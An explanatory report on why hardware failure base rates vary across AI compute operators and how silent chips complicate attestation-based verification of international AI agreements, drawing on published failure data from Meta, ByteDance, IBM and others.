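# Why hardware failure base rates differ across AI compute operators and states

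## What a failure base rate is and why chip monitoring depends on one

A hardware failure base rate is the rate at which machines stop working when their operators are not trying to hide anything. Engineers use these rates to decide how many spare parts to keep. The rates now also matter for proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). Under some of these proposals, AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, would regularly send reports about themselves to a verifier. The verifier is a body or state that checks whether the parties are keeping the agreement.

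Suppose a verifier keeps a register of the AI chips in some country, and a chip on the register stops reporting. The chip may have burned out. A technician may have switched off the whole server, the machine that usually holds eight such chips, to replace a fan. Or the operator (the company, laboratory or agency that runs the chips) may have disconnected it to use it for something the agreement forbids. The verifier can't tell these cases apart from a distance. One missing report therefore proves very little, and the verifier needs to know how often chips stop reporting at a site like this one when nobody is cheating.

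### How a chip reports on itself

The chip's report is an attestation, a signed message that proves the chip's identity and state to a verifier. The chip signs it with a private key, a secret number held inside the chip. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, describes how this works in Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service. The agent, a small program on the server, collects measurements from the running chip, signed with the chip's built-in credentials. It sends this evidence to a remote NVIDIA service, which compares it with reference values from the firmware build and returns a pass or a fail. These checks run daily or on demand.

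Locating a chip requires a further measurement. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described a then-unreleased feature that times messages between the chip and NVIDIA-run servers and estimates the chip's position from the delay. A signal in optical fiber travels roughly 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers from the server.

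Two published overviews of AI verification give this kind of self-reporting a large role. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, set on-chip location attestation beside plain inspection, in which foreign inspectors count chips and put up cameras. Inspection could start immediately but needs access to the data center. Attestation avoids that and might reveal only a chip's general location, but it needs new chips, or a second processor added beside the old ones, and it collapses if anyone extracts the private key, because the thief could then fake the chip's position. (A stolen key produces no missing reports at all. Counting silent chips does nothing against that kind of cheating.)

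Scher and Thiergart also describe "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a registry of what its chips have done and the verifier checks it. The operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Broken chips complicate this because the operator has no work to show for the hours when they weren't working.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification. One layer consists of security features inside the chips. Two use devices attached from outside (network taps, and analog sensors such as power meters), and three rely on people (whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence work). Much of the scheme consists of checking the declared (self-reported) uses of chips and then checking that no undeclared uses exist. The outside layers could help with a silent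 chip. A power meter, for instance, might support an operator's claim that a server is dead, but it could reveal little about a server that had left the building.

In a footnote, Baker and colleagues observe that a verifier could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. This presumption is reasonable when a government turns inspectors away, but it is harder to apply to chips, because the verifier first sees only a missing report whether the operator has refused to send it or a power supply has blown. A verifier would need to make some allowance for breakdowns before using the presumption.

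### What exists in December 2026

No known treaty requires states to have their AI chips report to an international verifier. Scher and Thiergart discuss future agreements and judge that the vast majority of the approaches they survey still need years of research and development. Baker and colleagues also say that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

The nearest thing to a legal duty is a proposed American export control. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) as H.R. 3447 in May 2025 to stop chips that American firms legally sell abroad from ending up in China. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by November the Senate had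 added it to its version of the annual defense act. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to put it in the final package. Congress has not yet passed that package, so the bill is not law.

Eastland describes the bill as directing the Commerce Department to require some way of tracking the location of exported AI chips or counting them, to prevent their diversion to countries such as China. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. To judge how many silent chips should raise suspicion, a chipmaker needs to know how many would go silent through ordinary hardware failure.

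Self-reporting by chips may not be the only way to comply. One draft before the House Rules Committee counted periodic on-site audits and periodic certifications by American companies as "chip security mechanisms", alongside location checks by ping (a short message that the chip must answer). An amendment that reached the House Rules Committee (2025) in late August was narrower. Within a year of enactment, it would require covered chips to have a mechanism that permits location verification before they are exported. The following May, CBO (2026), the budget office of Congress, listed on-site audits, legal attestations (statements by a person or company, not a chip's signature) and location trackers as possibilities. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were circulating revised language in November. The earlier drafts are therefore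 an uncertain guide to the final duties, although Eastland's sources spoke of minimal changes at the last stage.

NVIDIA has introduced chip monitoring before the law requires it. It launched Fleet Intelligence in 2025 for customers who wanted to monitor the health of their own chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* explained that customers install the open-source agent themselves and that NVIDIA cannot use it to switch a chip off. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia now had to enroll to become official NVIDIA partners. Enrollment elsewhere was still voluntary, and NVIDIA did not automatically receive every customer's location data.

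On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require all "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. NVIDIA says this will let customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control arm. It said the software currently covers more than 100,000 data-center chips. The number that can attest is probably lower, because the service monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but supports attestation only on the newer two generations.

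Something like the reporting half of a verification regime is being built, with one company and one government acting as verifiers and smuggling as the target. Less is visible of the other half, which deals with chips that stop reporting. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA has not disclosed enforcement procedures or penalties for customers who fail to comply. Any rule about how long a chip may go without reporting would presumably be part of those undisclosed procedures.

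### Failures, silences and expectations

A failure is an event that stops a chip or server from working until someone resets, repairs or replaces it. The failure rate is the number of failures per unit of running time. A convenient unit is 1,000 server-days, such as 1,000 servers running for one day or 100 servers running for ten. Repair time lasts from the failure until the chip or server is back in service, including any wait for parts.

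An operator can get these two quantities from its own maintenance logs. The verifier, working over a network, instead observes the missing share, which is the share of registered chips or servers from which it receives no valid attestation at a given time.

The base rate is the failure rate, or share of missing chips, that an honest operator would really show in given circumstances. The baseline is the figure the verifier expects. Because the verifier chooses the baseline, it can differ from the true base rate. If the baseline is well below a site's base rate, honest breakdowns there will look like evasion. If it is well above, an operator can hide some chips without exceeding the expected figure.

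Much of the published evidence on reliability concerns failed jobs, but a job can fail while its chips keep reporting. A job is a piece of work, such as a training run, that is often spread over many servers. It can crash because of a programming error while every chip it was using keeps attesting normally. It can also crash because one chip out of thousands broke, in which case the operator loses the whole job but the verifier loses only one chip's report. In Fleet Intelligence, too, a server with a fault can still report on time. According to NVIDIA's *Inventory*, the service marks a machine "Unhealthy" based on critical alerts, and a machine has to be in contact for new alerts to arrive.

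A chip can also be silent without being broken. The checks in NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting* point to several innocent causes: the agent is not running, the driver has not loaded, the server cannot look up the service's network address, or a firewall blocks the connection. Enrollment can also fail. An agent enrolls with a token, a kind of password, and NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* explains that tokens can expire and that the operator can revoke them. If a technician rebuilds a server after a repair and tries to enroll it with an expired token, the service will not recognize the machine even though it works. The engineer has finished the repair, but the verifier still cannot account for the server's chips. Chips stored in a warehouse as spares or being moved by truck are silent too.

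### From failure rate to missing share

For the part of the silence that does come from breakdowns, a short formula connects what the operator logs with what the verifier sees. Let r be the number of failures per server-day of running time and R the average repair time in days. Over a long period each server alternates between running, for 1/r days on average, and being out, for R days on average. The fraction of time it spends out is R divided by (1/r + R), which simplifies to

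missing share = rR / (1 + rR)

In a large group of servers that has settled into a steady state, the same fraction of the group is out at any moment.

If 1,000 servers fail at a rate of 5 per 1,000 server-days, r is 0.005 and an average server runs for 200 days between failures. With a 2-day repair, rR is 0.01 and the missing share is just under 1 percent, or about 10 servers. With a 20-day repair, rR is 0.1 and the missing share is 9.1 percent, or about 91 servers. The machines are equally reliable in both cases. In a country with 100,000 registered chips, the change in repair time alone would raise the number of silent chips from about 1,000 to about 9,100. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a small-to-medium installation, several of which might together carry out a large training run in secret. Slower repair can therefore add more silent chips than there are in an installation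 that a verifier might badly want to find.

The formula also shows why a failure rate alone is a poor guide to how many servers will be silent. In an invented example, nine failures in ten end with a one-hour reset, and the tenth needs a part that takes 20 days to arrive. The average repair time is then about 2 days, and at 5 failures per 1,000 server-days, about 10 servers in 1,000 are out, nearly all of them waiting for parts. If the operator considers resets too trivial to log as failures, its recorded failure rate drops tenfold, to 0.5 per 1,000 server-days, and its recorded repair time rises to 20 days. The share of servers missing hardly changes, because the product rR is almost the same. Two operators' published failure rates can therefore differ by a factor of ten even though a verifier finds almost the same share of servers missing at each. A verifier who asked for one attestation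 a day would miss most of the resets anyway, since a one-hour outage has only a 1-in-24 chance of covering the moment of the check.

The formula assumes a steady state, but a power cut can stop a whole site from reporting at once, and a new data center has not had time to build up a queue of repairs. The formula also assumes that every failed server returns to service. At 5 failures per 1,000 server-days, 1,000 servers have roughly 1,800 failures a year. If the operator scrapped the server after 1 percent of those failures and did not remove it from the register, about 18 more servers would permanently stop reporting each year, and the missing share would rise slowly even though nothing suspicious had happened. A verifier could avoid some of this trouble by counting every broken chip as a working one, but that would disadvantage operators whose chips break often.

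The two quantities in the formula also have largely different causes. How often a server fails depends on things like the age and design of its chips, the heat and dust in the data hall, the steadiness of the electricity and the care with which the staff run it. How long it stays out of service depends more on whether there is a spare in stock, whether the maker will honor a warranty, and whether a replacement can cross a border. A site can therefore have few failures but long outages, or the reverse. A verifier could use one baseline for every operator and state only if r and R, or at least their product, were roughly the same everywhere.

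## How far measured failure rates differ between large operators

The failure rate, r in that formula, varies several-fold among the few operators that publish one. It is harder to say how much of the variation lies in the machines and how much in the counting. Nobody has given identical AI servers to different operators and compared the breakdowns, but two clusters at Meta come fairly close. (A cluster is a group of servers linked by a fast network so that they can share a job.)

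### Two sister clusters at Meta

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2025) analyzes 11 months of records, ending in mid-2024, from two Meta clusters. The records cover 4 million jobs and more than 150 million chip-hours. Meta built both clusters to the same design template, with eight NVIDIA A100 chips in every server. RSC-1 has about 16,000 chips and runs all kinds of machine-learning work, including training large language models. RSC-2 has about 8,000 chips and runs mainly computer vision work. The two are about equally busy, with 83 and 85 percent of their capacity in use, respectively.

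RSC-1 had 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days and RSC-2 had 2.34. These rates differ by a factor of 2.8, even though the two clusters have the same owner, chips and server design.

Kokolis and colleagues calculated these rates from jobs that ran on more than 128 chips. They counted a failure when a job ended because a server had stopped responding, or when a job failed and Meta's automatic tests found a fault during its last 10 minutes or the 5 minutes after it ended. They then divided the number of failures by the server-days these jobs had used.

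"Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters" suggests that some of the difference between RSC-1 and RSC-2 comes from their workloads, because different jobs trigger different faults. Its example is the file-system mount, the connection through which a server reads shared storage. The paper's breakdown by cause covers jobs of all sizes and gives rates per chip-hour. Multiplying these by 192 (eight chips for 24 hours) gives about 1.7 mount failures per 1,000 server-days on RSC-1 and 0.6 on RSC-2. Workload explains only part of the difference, and some faults were more frequent on RSC-2. Uncorrected memory errors on the chips, for example, occurred about 0.7 times per 1,000 server-days there, against 0.3 on RSC-1.

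The ranking depends on which jobs one counts. Over jobs of every size, the rates by cause add up to about 8.9 per 1,000 server-days on RSC-1 and 12.0 on RSC-2, so RSC-2, which looked better before, now looks worse. The reversal comes from servers that stopped responding, at a rate of 3.1 on RSC-1 and 8.1 on RSC-2. Part of this gap may be an artifact, because RSC-2 runs many one-chip jobs, and if eight of them share a server that fails, the records may show eight failures. Kokolis and colleagues also mention a group of related jobs that caused several such failures. Still, an unresponsive server is the closest match in these records to a server that stops attesting, so a verifier might reasonably care more about this category than about the headline rates.

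The rate also varied within a single cluster. Over 30-day windows, RSC-1's rate ranged from about 2.5 to about 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days, a sevenfold range, much wider than the gap between the two clusters. Kokolis and colleagues identify causes for several of the peaks. In late 2023, a bug in the driver, the software that controls the chips, was the main source of failed jobs until a patch fixed it. In the spring of 2024, mount failures became prominent. In early summer, a handful of servers produced a burst of failures in InfiniBand links, which carry data between servers during training.

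If every failure silenced a whole server for two days, then by the formula in the last section RSC-1 would have about 80 silent chips in steady state at the low rate and about 540 at the high one, with no change of owner, site or chip. This probably overstates the difference. Resetting a chip can clear a driver fault. A broken InfiniBand link affects the network that carries training data, but scheduling traffic in these clusters runs over separate Ethernet connections. If attestations also went over Ethernet, the chip could presumably keep reporting until a technician pulled the server for repair.

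### The more an operator checks, the more it records

The spring 2024 peak followed a change in how Meta looked for faults. Its servers run automatic health checks every five minutes, testing, for example, whether a chip is accessible or the shared storage is mounted. If a server fails a severe check, the scheduler removes it at once and moves its jobs elsewhere. After a milder warning, the server finishes its current job first. In both cases it stays out of use until it passes every check again.

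Meta added several checks during the 11 months, usually after someone reported a problem the existing checks had missed. Kokolis and colleagues found that a new check tends to raise the recorded failure rate because it detects a failure mode that was probably already there.

This can happen because a crashed job enters the hardware statistics only if the server went dead or a check fired at about the time of the crash. Otherwise it stays among the ordinary failed jobs, most of which presumably have nothing to do with hardware. On RSC-1, about 24 percent of all jobs failed, while hardware failures, as Kokolis and colleagues count them, affected only about 0.2 percent. If a new check moved 1 in 100 of the failed jobs into the hardware statistics, the share of jobs with a recorded hardware failure would more than double, although the same jobs would have crashed on the same machines.

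Measured failure rates also depend on how many kinds of check an operator runs. Each chip connects to the rest of its server through a link called PCIe, and NVIDIA's driver writes a numbered error code, an XID, when it detects that a chip has dropped off that link. On RSC-1, the larger cluster, 57 percent of PCIe failures came without the matching code, as did 37 percent on RSC-2, so an operator that read only XIDs would have missed them.

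Checks also take servers out of service, and if the repair interrupts attestation, the missing share actually rises, not just the recorded failure rate. A less watchful operator might leave the same faulty server running, with its chips still reporting on time. If a verifier set the baseline from recorded failures at operators with few checks, a careful operator could look suspicious because of its maintenance. Conversely, an operator that wanted a generous allowance could add sensitive checks and report every warning as a failure.

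### Newer counts from Meta, ByteDance and a Blackwell cluster

A newer figure from Meta is lower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring training job on about 32,000 chips that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Hardware caused 78 percent of them, or about 1.8 per 1,000 servers per day.

Meta's list of 678 interruptions combines hardware faults with other causes. The two largest categories are faults in the chips' high-bandwidth memory, with 155 interruptions, and in PCIe devices, with 122, but the list also includes 48 software bugs and 42 cases of server maintenance. Another 37 interruptions came from numerical errors, in which a machine keeps running but computes wrong results. Meta's engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, so the same errors could be counted as 37 interruptions or seven bad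 servers. A verifier might have recorded none of them, since a chip that miscalculates can presumably still sign a report.

Salpekar and colleagues also report from their production data that a training run on 100,000 chips has a failure every 18 minutes. That is 80 failures a day over 12,500 eight-chip servers, or 6.4 per 1,000 server-days. At the per-server rate from the 32,000-chip job, a run of this size would have a failure about every 50 minutes. The two figures can't both describe servers that fail independently at one constant rate, so either the larger run has additional causes of failure or the two counts include different things.

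ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has published incident counts for two training jobs on a cluster of 1,200 servers with 9,600 Hopper chips (the NVIDIA generation after the A100). Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, sort the incidents by how the company's software resolved them. In the first job, which lasted three months, 143 incidents ended with the software removing one or more servers from the job. The second job lasted one month and had 80 such incidents. If both jobs used the whole cluster, the rates are about 1.3 and 2.2 per 1,000 server-days, so here too the same cluster had different rates under different work.

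ByteDance also evicts some healthy servers. When its software can't isolate the faulty machine, it removes a whole group of servers that work in sequence, for example eight, of which typically only one or two are faulty. Fifteen of the 143 incidents in the first job were group evictions. If each of these removed eight servers and every other incident removed one, the job lost 248 servers in total. That is 2.3 removals per 1,000 server-days, compared with 1.3 incidents.

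Data on Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, are scarce. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 55 days in late 2025 on a cluster of 63 servers with a total of 504 B200 chips. Lablup, which makes software for managing such clusters, ran the cluster with SK Telecom, the model developer Upstage, NVIDIA Korea and the storage company VAST Data. Sixty of the servers trained a language model and three were spares.

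The report contains at least five totals that could be called the number of failures. XID codes identified 10 chip failures, and another three chip failures left no code, which makes 13. The cluster went down 14 times. A table lists 17 failure events. When Lablup counted each affected server separately, it found 21 failures, of which 4 were only slowdowns and 4 had no known cause. Over 3,465 server-days, these totals give rates of 2.9, 3.8, 4.0, 4.9 and 6.1 per 1,000 server-days. The highest rate is about twice the lowest, even though all five cover the same machines in the same weeks.

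Even the right total would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate, because the cluster is small. If failures came at random, 13 in 3,465 server-days would be compatible with a true rate of about 2.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 server-days (a 95 percent interval). The true uncertainty is probably larger, because failures tend to recur on the same servers. The 10 failures with codes happened on only seven servers, one of which failed three times.

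Rack-scale Blackwell systems make it harder to choose a unit for counting failures. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 chips in one rack as a single domain. Google Cloud's *A developer’s guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale* warns that operators must now manage each domain as a whole, because a problem can affect several of the trays inside. If a repair required stopping the whole rack, 72 chips would stop at once, as many as in nine ordinary servers. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) treats the GB200's unreliability as a separate topic, but nobody seems to have published a failure rate with a clear denominator for a large fleet of these racks yet.

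### The older record

Most of the best-known figures date from 2024 or earlier. The most famous comes from Meta's training of Llama 3, a language model with 405 billion parameters. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, the run used 16,384 H100 chips for 54 days and had 419 unexpected interruptions, 78 percent of them from hardware. With eight chips per server, the run used 2,048 servers for a total of 110,592 server-days. That gives about 3.8 interruptions per 1,000 server-days, or 3.0 from hardware alone. Lablup describes the cluster as having "up to" 16,384 chips, so if the run used fewer for part of the time, the true rate was somewhat higher.

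IBM's figure is the lowest available and has the narrowest definition. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports that an average of about 2 percent of host machines crashed each month over two years, with a worst case of 5 percent, or about 0.7 and 1.6 crashes per 1,000 server-days. IBM lists subtler hardware failures separately, including failed chips and corrupted memory, because they usually don't crash the host. The 2 percent also excludes its most frequent problem, PCIe links that drop to a lower speed. For a verifier, this narrow count may be more useful than broader ones, since a crashed host stops all of its chips from reporting. The main cause of these crashes was failure of the board that carries the chips, and in most cases the vendor had to fix or replace the machine.

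Alibaba's evidence comes from a single large job. *Enhancing Large-Scale AI Training Efficiency* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports 40 crashes in one month on 4,096 chips in a newly deployed cluster, or 2.6 per 1,000 server-days. Of the 40 crashes, 33 (82.5 percent) came from particular servers or devices, and the rest came from wider problems.

Earlier training runs widen the range further. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, reports one or two chip failures a week on the 384 chips that trained BLOOM, an openly published language model. With eight chips per server, that is 3 to 6 failures per 1,000 server-days. It also reports more than 40 interruptions in two weeks on 992 chips for OPT-175B, an early large model from Meta. That is more than 23 per 1,000 server-days, over three times the 11-month rate on RSC-1, though it includes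 interruptions that hardware did not cause.

### The rates side by side

The table converts the main counts to a common unit. The conversion assumes eight chips per server where the operator reports only the number of chips, and 30-day months (30.4 days for IBM's long-run average).

| Fleet and source | What the operator counted | Arithmetic | Per 1,000 server-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta RSC-1, A100 (Kokolis and colleagues) | Large jobs that failed through a dead server or a detected fault | As published | 6.50 |
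| Meta RSC-2, A100 (Kokolis and colleagues) | The same | As published | 2.34 |
| Meta, about 32,000 chips (Salpekar and colleagues) | Interruptions of one recurring job | As published | 2.3 (hardware: 1.8) |
| ByteDance, first job, Hopper (Wan and colleagues) | Incidents that ended in eviction | 143 ÷ (1,200 × 90) | 1.3 |
| ByteDance, second job, Hopper (Wan and colleagues) | The same | 80 ÷ (1,200 × 30) | 2.2 |
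| SK Telecom and partners, B200 (Lablup) | Five different totals | 10 to 21 ÷ (63 × 55) | 2.9 to 6.1 |
| Llama 3, H100, history (*The Ghost in the Datacenter*) | Unexpected interruptions | 419 ÷ (2,048 × 54) | 3.8 (hardware: 3.0) |
| Alibaba, history (Dong and colleagues) | Crashes of one job | 40 ÷ (512 × 30) | 2.6 |
| IBM, history (*The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development*) | Crashes of host machines | 2% ÷ 30.4 (worst case 5%) | 0.7 (worst case 1.6) |

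The rates span a factor of about 10, from IBM's average to RSC-1, but part of that gap comes from differences in what the companies count as failures rather than in reliability. IBM counts only crashed hosts, while Meta's total for RSC-1 includes cases where the connection to shared storage is missing. IBM's rate would have been higher under Meta's rule, but nobody outside IBM can say by how much. The comparison between RSC-1 and RSC-2 is the firmest in the table because the same people applied the same rule to both. Those rates still differ by a factor of 2.8, though including small jobs reverses the order.

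### How the units go wrong

The problem gets worse when papers repeat each other's figures. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Huawei, states that 2 to 5 percent of nodes (servers) have hardware failures each month. This is evidently IBM's figure, but IBM gave 2 percent as its average and 5 percent as its worst case. A verifier who took the middle of that range as a baseline would expect 3.5 percent, 1.75 times IBM's average.

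Llama 3's figure has changed in a similar way. Wan and colleagues cite Meta as reporting a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours, which would be about 466 failures over 54 days. But there were only 419 unexpected interruptions from all causes, and hardware caused about 327 of them, or one every four hours. The 2.78-hour figure may include planned interruptions.

The largest confusion concerns ByteDance, which recorded 38,236 failures with clear error messages across its whole platform in three months, from 778,135 jobs. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* presents this total beside the three-month job on 9,600 chips, as if all the failures had happened there. Dividing the total by that job's server-days would give about 354 failures per 1,000 server-days, some 270 times the job's actual eviction rate. The total also consists largely of problems that don't break a chip, such as processors running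 out of ordinary memory and disks filling up. Only 76 of the listed incidents involve an unavailable chip. Nobody can turn these platform-wide numbers into a failure rate without knowing how many servers the platform has.

Other sources also omit the denominator needed to calculate a failure rate. *Minder* (Deng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports that training tasks in ByteDance's 2023 data had an average of two faults a day. That would be about 16 faults per 1,000 server-days for a task with 128 servers, but about 2 for a task with 1,024. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), on the cluster of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, attributes 42.57 percent of XID errors to the NVLink connections between chips. This breakdown can guide repairs, but it doesn't show how often anything fails.

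Even the careful paper by Kokolis and colleagues contains two failure figures that don't agree. It gives 7.9 hours as the average time to failure for a job on 1,024 chips, a number the Huawei paper repeats. A job that size runs on 128 servers, so 7.9 hours implies about 24 failures per 1,000 server-days. The paper's published rate for RSC-1 is 6.50, which would give about 29 hours. A verifier who built a baseline from the 7.9 hours would allow more than three times as many failures as one who used the cluster-wide rate.

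A common unit therefore doesn't make the counts comparable. An interruption happens to a job, while a fault is a condition of a machine and may not interrupt anything. Operators replace hardware when resets and repairs have failed. A chip can need replacing even when no XID error has appeared, as happened in the Korean-run cluster when one became invisible to its server. None of the operators in the table counted chips that failed silently as a separate category.

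### Who publishes, and who does not

The operators in the table chose to publish, and their reasons may bias the numbers in either direction. Several of the papers introduce a tool for handling failures, which gives the researchers some reason to pick a job that failed often. Dong and colleagues describe their job as representative but also as one of their largest. But a company with an embarrassing failure rate has little reason to publish it, especially if it rents its chips to others.

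Nearly all of these operators are also rich and technically strong. They buy servers by the hundred or thousand and employ engineers who can trace a wrong number in a training run to one machine. NVIDIA was a partner in the Korean-run cluster. Many of the rates also come from servers running a large job, and operators routinely exclude machines that have failed repeatedly from such jobs. A verifier's register would include those excluded machines, as well as machines in small companies, universities and ministries that have no published failure statistics. Failure rates among these machines could well be higher, but these sources don't show by how much.

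None of these sources gives a failure rate for a state, and grouping the operators by home country reveals little about differences between states. The two Chinese companies' rates, between 1.3 and 2.6, fall inside the two American companies' range of 0.7 to 6.5, which is so wide mainly because IBM and Meta counted different things. An operator's chips may also be outside its home country. To get a base rate for a state, a verifier would have to collect logs from many operators there, including the weak ones, and have them all apply the same definition of a failure, preferably one based on missed attestations.

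## How operating skill changes the failure rate

Operators running their first AI cluster may break more hardware, take longer to fix it, or keep worse records than the experienced companies that publish failure rates.

Operating skill can be called operational maturity. A mature operator tests hardware before using it, detects faults early, removes servers that keep failing, updates firmware (the software built into the hardware), keeps trained staff and follows written procedures.

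Skill can't explain every difference between operators. Meta runs both RSC-1 and RSC-2, yet RSC-1 had 2.8 times the failure rate of RSC-2. Kokolis and colleagues found that Meta also replaced chips in RSC-1 about three times as often, possibly because its workloads were heavier. A verifier therefore couldn't conclude from a threefold difference between two operators that one of them was incompetent.

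### What each practice changes

| Practice | Effect on failures | Effect on time out of service | Effect on the operator's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Fewer in service, because some weak parts fail the test | Little | Test failures may never enter the log |
| Detecting faults | Fewer repeat crashes, though the first fault still occurs | Faster diagnosis, but more servers go in for repair | Recorded rate rises |
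| Removing repeat offenders | Fewer among the servers that remain | Removed servers may stay off for weeks | Recorded rate falls even if no machine improves |
| Updating firmware and drivers | Can end one type of fault or introduce another | Brief restarts | A fault type appears or disappears |
| Keeping trained staff | Fewer mistakes in installation and maintenance | Shorter, especially at night and on weekends | More failures get the right cause |
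| Following procedures | Fewer self-inflicted outages | Repaired servers rejoin promptly | More complete logs |

How testing before use affects a verifier depends on when the operator registers its chips. If the operator registers them on delivery, a chip that fails its test is on the register but silent from the start. If it registers them after testing, the verifier never learns that the failed chip existed. Testing also misses many defects. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026), which presents a simulator of AI clusters, argues that modern hardware has become hard to test thoroughly when new, so lasting defects now appear throughout a server's working life.

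### From 2 percent a day to 0.1 percent

vivo AI Lab's *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) shows the largest before-and-after change in failure rate. The lab, part of the Chinese phone maker vivo, trained this small model for phones and similar devices on the company's own cluster of "thousands" of chips. After engineers targeted recurring problems, such as memory errors and calculations that returned NaN ("not a number", an invalid result), the daily hardware failure rate fell from 2 percent to 0.1 percent.

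The engineers now run diagnostics before training to find defective or slow machines and unstable network links. During training, automatic monitoring isolates a faulty machine and restarts the work. Afterwards they study any new type of failure and improve the diagnostics. They also keep repaired machines out of large training runs, because those machines are more likely to fail again.

vivo AI Lab doesn't define a failure, though, or give the period over which the rate fell or the exact size of the cluster. It doesn't even specify what the percentages are percentages of. If they refer to servers, the rate fell from 20 to 1 per 1,000 server-days, from about three times RSC-1's rate to slightly above IBM's average. If they refer to chips, and each server holds eight, it fell from 160 to 8. Servers seem the likelier reading, because 2 percent of 2,048 chips (the largest number the lab mentions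 using together) would be 41 failures a day.

Part of the drop may also not come from sturdier hardware. Excluding machines that have failed before lowers the failure rate inside the training run, but those machines still exist. A new cluster's failure rate may fall on its own as the weakest parts fail and the operator replaces them. Fixing miscalculations would improve the training run without changing the missing share. The figures are decent evidence that early failure rates can be very high and that engineers can lower them, but weak evidence that good operation makes hardware 20 times as reliable.

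### Meta's search for servers that fail again and again

Meta has documented repeat failures much better. Kokolis and colleagues call a server a "lemon" if it repeatedly causes jobs to fail but ordinary health checks and repairs don't identify it as faulty. Researchers at Meta used to keep their own lists of servers to avoid, but this was slow, and excluding too many servers could leave the cluster short of capacity.

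Meta's engineers looked at tens of signals for each server and settled on seven:

- the number of jobs whose users had excluded the server
- the number of different XID error codes it had produced
- the number of repair tickets
- the number of times it had left the scheduler's pool
- the number of multi-server jobs it had caused to fail
- the number of single-server jobs it had caused to fail
- its failure rate on single-server jobs

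The thresholds were set by hand, using 28 days of data from RSC-1. Users had excluded many servers from at least one job, but these exclusions did not correlate strongly with actual failures.

The method found 40 lemons, 24 on RSC-1 (1.2 percent of the cluster) and 16 on RSC-2 (1.7 percent). More than 85 percent of them failed a test, so a few may have been healthy. The most common causes were the AI chips (28 percent), ordinary memory modules (21 percent) and PCIe (15 percent). Another 8 percent came from the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server, which an operator can often fix without replacing anything.

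After Meta began detecting lemons, servers that repeatedly cause jobs to fail, the share of large jobs (512 chips or more) that failed dropped from 14 percent to 4 percent. Lemons made up only 1.2 percent of the servers on RSC-1, one of Meta's clusters, but a large job needs all of its servers to work. A 512-chip job uses 64 servers, so if the scheduler picks them at random, the chance of getting at least one lemon is 1 − 0.988^64, or about 54 percent. For a 1,024-chip job it is 79 percent. Lemons were also involved in 13 percent of RSC-1's daily jobs, presumably because a server that has just crashed its job is free to receive another.

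The paper doesn't describe a comparison group, and RSC-1's failure rate could vary sevenfold from one 30-day window to another, so a quiet period may account for some of the drop. Kokolis and colleagues also claim that detection can improve the completion rate of large jobs by over 30 percent. That is hard to reconcile with their own numbers, in which the share of jobs without a failure rises from 86 to 96 percent, an improvement of about 12 percent. Still, the physical test results make it hard to attribute the lemon nodes to chance.

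### Removing bad servers can increase the missing share

Pattabiraman and colleagues explain repeat failures by distinguishing random failures from systematic ones. A random failure, such as a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, can happen in any server and doesn't make that server more likely to fail again. A systematic failure comes from a lasting problem, such as a manufacturing defect or a wrong configuration, and tends to recur in the same machine. They cite research in which systematic failures were orders of magnitude more frequent than random ones, and a small share of servers accounted for most of them.

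In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 servers, 980 each fail once per 1,000 days of running, and the other 20 have a defect that makes them fail 100 times as often. Repairs take one day but never cure the defect. The fleet has about 2.8 failures per 1,000 server-days, and about 3 servers are silent on an average day. If a skilled operator identifies the 20 defective servers and switches them off, the failure rate drops to 1 per 1,000 server-days, but about 21 servers are silent. The share of silent servers has risen sevenfold even though the operator did what it should. It stays that high until the operator repairs the 20 servers properly, replaces them or takes them off the register.

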